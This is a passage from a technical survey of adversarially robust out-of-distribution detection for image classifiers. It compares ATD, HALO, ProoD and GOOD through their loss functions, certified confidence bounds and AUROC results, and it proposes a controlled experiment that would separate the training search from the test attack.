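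Real detectors are sensitive to the same choice. Mirzaei and colleagues replaced the auxiliary photographs in ALOE and ATD with house numbers, handwritten digits or Gaussian noise and kept everything else the same. Both methods became notably worse at telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, particularly under attack.

### ATD and its adversarially trained discriminator

ATD is the clearest case of matched training on both sides. Azizmalayeri and colleagues built it from three networks. The first is a classifier trained with HAT, without its last layer, which turns an image into a feature vector $f(x)$ and stays fixed. A generator $G$ turns random noise into artificial feature vectors. The discriminator $D$ learns to give high values to features of normal images and low values to everything else:

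$$\begin{aligned}
&\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log \min_\delta D(f(x+\delta))\right] \\
&+ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\log\left(1-\max_\delta D(f(x'+\delta))\right)\right] \\
&+ (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{noise}}\left[-\log\left(1-D(G(z))\right)\right]
\end{aligned}$$

The discriminator $D$ minimises this loss, and the generator is trained to produce features that $D$ classifies as normal. The inner searches run PGD on the pixels, through the fixed feature network, to optimise the same output that the deployed detector compares with a threshold.

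Without perturbations, the ideal discriminator compares the density of normal features, $p_{\text{in}}$, with a mixture of real outliers and generated features:

$$D = \frac{p_{\text{in}}}{p_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,p_{\text{out}} + (1-\alpha)\,p_G}$$

If the generator became perfect, $p_G$ would equal $p_{\text{in}}$. With no real outliers ($\alpha = 0$), $D$ would be 0.5 everywhere and useless for detection. With $\alpha$ above zero, $D$ would simplify to $1/(2-\alpha+\alpha/r)$, where $r = p_{\text{in}}/p_{\text{out}}$, and would still rank inputs by the likelihood ratio. The real outliers therefore add variety and also keep $D$ useful for detection. Once training includes attacks, both classes contain perturbed features, and $D$ no longer estimates the ratio between the clean distributions.

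The third term of the loss, which covers generated samples, does not use an adversarial search. Azizmalayeri and colleagues found that training was more stable when they attacked only the real normal images and real outliers. One of their reasons is that the generator already produces samples that exploit the discriminator's weaknesses. Generated features also have no corresponding pixels, so a pixel budget would not apply.

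They illustrate the choice with points in a plane, where an attacker can move each coordinate by up to 1. Training against attacks on the normal points widened the accepted region around them, which protects against ID→OOD attacks. Training against attacks on the real outliers tightened the boundary near those outliers, which slightly improved robustness on outliers but could reduce it on normal points. Training against attacks on generated points, which were redrawn every epoch, did not produce robustness to attacks on outliers. Training against attacks on both real sets produced a compromise between the first two boundaries.

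HALO's toy experiment needed no such compromise because its regions were far enough apart. Azizmalayeri and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of robustness may conflict. They certainly conflict when a normal point and an outlier can be perturbed into the same input, because no detector can then classify both correctly, whatever its training objective.

In Lyons Keenan and colleagues' comparison, ATD beat ATOM in every attacked setting, with the largest gains where the attack changed normal images. It also beat ALOE, whose training search differs from its test attack. But HALO did better than ATD on average, even though HALO's training search doesn't use the score it deploys. MNIST also inflates ATD's average. When both normal images and outliers are attacked, ATD's AUROC is 48.9% over all six outlier sets and 39.6% without MNIST.

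Much of HALO's lead comes from the feature network. The original version of ATD used features from a network that had trained on extra images with automatically assigned labels, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues left those images out of their main comparison. When they trained both methods with the extra images, for 400 epochs instead of 50, the averages were these:

| Method | Clean | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
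|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATD with extra images | 91.2 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 59.1 |
| HALO with extra images | 93.3 | 80.0 | 80.1 | 60.8 |

With both sides attacked, HALO's lead shrank from 12.9 points to 1.7. On photographs of places, ATD was ahead under OOD→ID attacks, 76.06% to 74.14%. Better features thus added about ten points to ATD without a change in its training objective, and such differences could account for the effect in every comparison between matched and unmatched methods. With both sides attacked, ATD scored 69.3% in the results Azizmalayeri and colleagues reported and 48.9% in the later comparison. The extra images also explain part of this gap, though the test outliers differed too.

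### ProoD and certified confidence

PGD gives a lower limit on the damage an attacker can do. ProoD, the method of Meinke and colleagues, trains with an upper limit instead. It combines a classifier, which supplies $p(k|x,i)$, with a separate binary discriminator, which supplies $p(i|x)$:

$$p_k(x) = p(i|x)\,p(k|x,i) + \frac{1-p(i|x)}{K}$$

This is the output that outlier exposure learns in the ideal case, but ProoD computes it from two networks. The detector uses the largest of these probabilities, so the deployed score is $s_3$. Mixing in a uniform distribution does not change which class has the highest probability, so the combined model assigns the same labels as the classifier.

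The certified part is the discriminator, whose log-odds are $g(x)$. Interval bound propagation starts with the allowed range of each pixel and computes bounds on each layer's values from the bounds on the layer before. For example, if a unit computes $2x_1 - 3x_2 + 1$, with $x_1$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.1 and 0.3, its highest possible value is $1.2 - 0.3 + 1 = 1.9$. The last layer gives an upper bound $\bar g(x)$ on the log-odds under any allowed perturbation.

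The calculation can overestimate the true maximum because it treats the inputs to each unit as independent. For example, if two units copy the same pixel and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but for a pixel between 0.4 and 0.6 the calculation gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2.

Training uses the bound on outliers only:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-g(x)}\right)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[\log\left(1+e^{\bar g(x')}\right)\right]$$

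This outlier loss is at least as large as the true worst-case loss, so a low value proves that the worst case is also low. A low loss found by PGD doesn't prove this, because PGD can miss the worst case.

The discriminator's bound also limits the confidence of the combined model. Whatever the classifier does, $p(k|x,i)$ is at most 1, which gives

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\max_k\, p_k(x+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} p(i|x+\delta) + \frac{1}{K}$$

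The right-hand side becomes a certificate when the maximum comes from $\bar g$. With ten classes and a certified maximum of 0.3 for $p(i|x+\delta)$, the confidence cannot exceed $0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37$, even if an attacker makes the classifier certain that a house number is a truck. If the certified maximum is 0.95, the bound is 0.955, which excludes almost no confidence values.

So ProoD certifies one score, $s_1$, and deploys another, $s_3$. This mismatch is harmless on outliers because an inequality links the two scores, and it makes training easier. An earlier method, GOOD, applied interval bounds to the classifier's own confidence, the score it deployed. It needed bounds on the differences between all pairs of class logits, worked only with fairly shallow networks, and reached about 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10. ProoD needs a single bound, and its classifier can have any architecture.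 Meinke and colleagues found ProoD's discriminator much more stable to train than GOOD and reported almost no loss of accuracy.

The classifier still matters for clean outliers, on which its own output is nearly uniform. It trains with the outlier-exposure loss on the combined output, while the discriminator stays fixed so that its bound remains valid. If an attack makes the classifier confident on an outlier, only the discriminator's low $p(i|x)$ keeps the combined confidence low.

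The discriminator's loss weights normal images and worst-case outliers equally, which tends to make $p(i|x)$ low everywhere. Adding a constant $\Delta$ to the log-odds corrects for this and corresponds to assuming that outliers are rarer. It doesn't change how the discriminator ranks images, but it loosens the confidence bound. With $\Delta = 3$, the certified maximum of $p(i|x)$ rises from 0.3 to 0.90 and the confidence bound rises from 0.37 to 0.91. Meinke and colleagues do not learn $\Delta$ during training, because training would increase it to raise confidence on normal images, and the guarantee would disappear.

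The guarantee does not cover attacks on normal images. An attacker who lowers $p(i|x)$ for an image of a horse from 0.95 to 0.05 can reduce the confidence from 0.955 to 0.145, and the training does not discourage this. Meinke and colleagues exclude this case deliberately. They argue that some perturbed versions of a normal image are so atypical that a detector should arguably treat them as outliers, and that robustness on normal images reduces accuracy. The first argument is weaker in applications such as driving, where a car that treats a perturbed stop sign as an outlier has failed to recognise it.

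The certificate also doesn't guarantee that the detector will catch a new kind of outlier. It gives an upper bound on the confidence around each particular image, and for an unfamiliar image that bound may be too high to be useful. It covers only changes within the chosen $L_\infty$ budget, which excludes rotations and large patches. Meinke and colleagues add a separate guarantee against the overconfidence of ReLU networks far from their training data by forcing the weights in the discriminator's last layer to be negative.

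### A comparison that would separate training from attack

The evidence from these four methods is indirect because none of the comparisons above changes the training search and the test attack independently on the same network. In the closest comparison, Lyons Keenan and colleagues crafted perturbations on each of two detectors, HALO and ATD, and tested them on the other. The table gives AUROC with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and attacks on both sides.

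| Detector | Outliers | Its own attack | The other detector's attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO | CIFAR-100 | 45.48 | 69.15 |
| ATD | CIFAR-100 | 43.80 | 67.96 |
| HALO | SVHN | 57.52 | 83.52 |
| ATD | SVHN | 53.32 | 78.95 |

Direct attacks were about 24 to 26 points stronger. But each swap changes both the objective and the network that supplies the gradients, so the results cannot show how much of the difference comes from the objective.

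*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) varies the objective of the test attack for a related problem, detecting adversarially altered inputs. It compares attacks on two detection scores computed from one classifier. Each score was generally most vulnerable to an attack on that score. This supports testing a detector with attacks on its own score, but it gives no information about training.

A direct experiment could use a background-class network and hold the architecture, normal data, outliers, budget and weight updates fixed. Every run would minimise the ordinary cross-entropy on whatever images its search returned. Only the search would change:

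| Run | Search on outliers | Search on normal images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | None |
| 2 | Raise $s_1$ | Raise the label loss |
| 3 | Raise $s_1$ | Lower $s_1$ |
| 4 | Raise $s_2$ | Lower $s_2$ |
| 5 | Move the output away from its clean value | The same |

Run 2 is ordinary adversarial training with a background class. Run 5 uses a search like HALO's. The evaluator would attack every network through each of $s_1$, $s_2$ and the label loss, in both directions. The main result for each deployed score would be the AUROC under the most damaging perturbation of each image, reported alongside the full grid of single-attack results.

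Runs 2 and 3 differ only on normal images, so comparing them under $s_1$ would measure the harm from the mismatch in the cross-entropy decomposition. Comparing runs 3 and 4 would test the wider claim. If matching matters, run 3 should do better when the detector uses $s_1$, and run 4 should do better when it uses $s_2$. If the same run does better in both cases, its search is probably better for some other reason, such as smoother gradients. Repeating the runs with 10 and 40 search steps would help distinguish a poor objective from a good one that PGD cannot optimise quickly.

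Using three random seeds per run would require training 15 networks for each number of steps, and the differences between runs would have to exceed the variation between seeds. The results should also include clean accuracy and accuracy under a classification attack, because run 3 might protect the detector while leaving the predicted labels easier to change.

For a discriminator like ATD's, the corresponding experiment would keep the feature network fixed and train $D$ twice, once with perturbations chosen to change $D$'s output and once with perturbations chosen to change the label the original HAT classifier assigns. The second search doesn't use $D$, so if it produced an equally robust detector, most of the robustness would come from the features.
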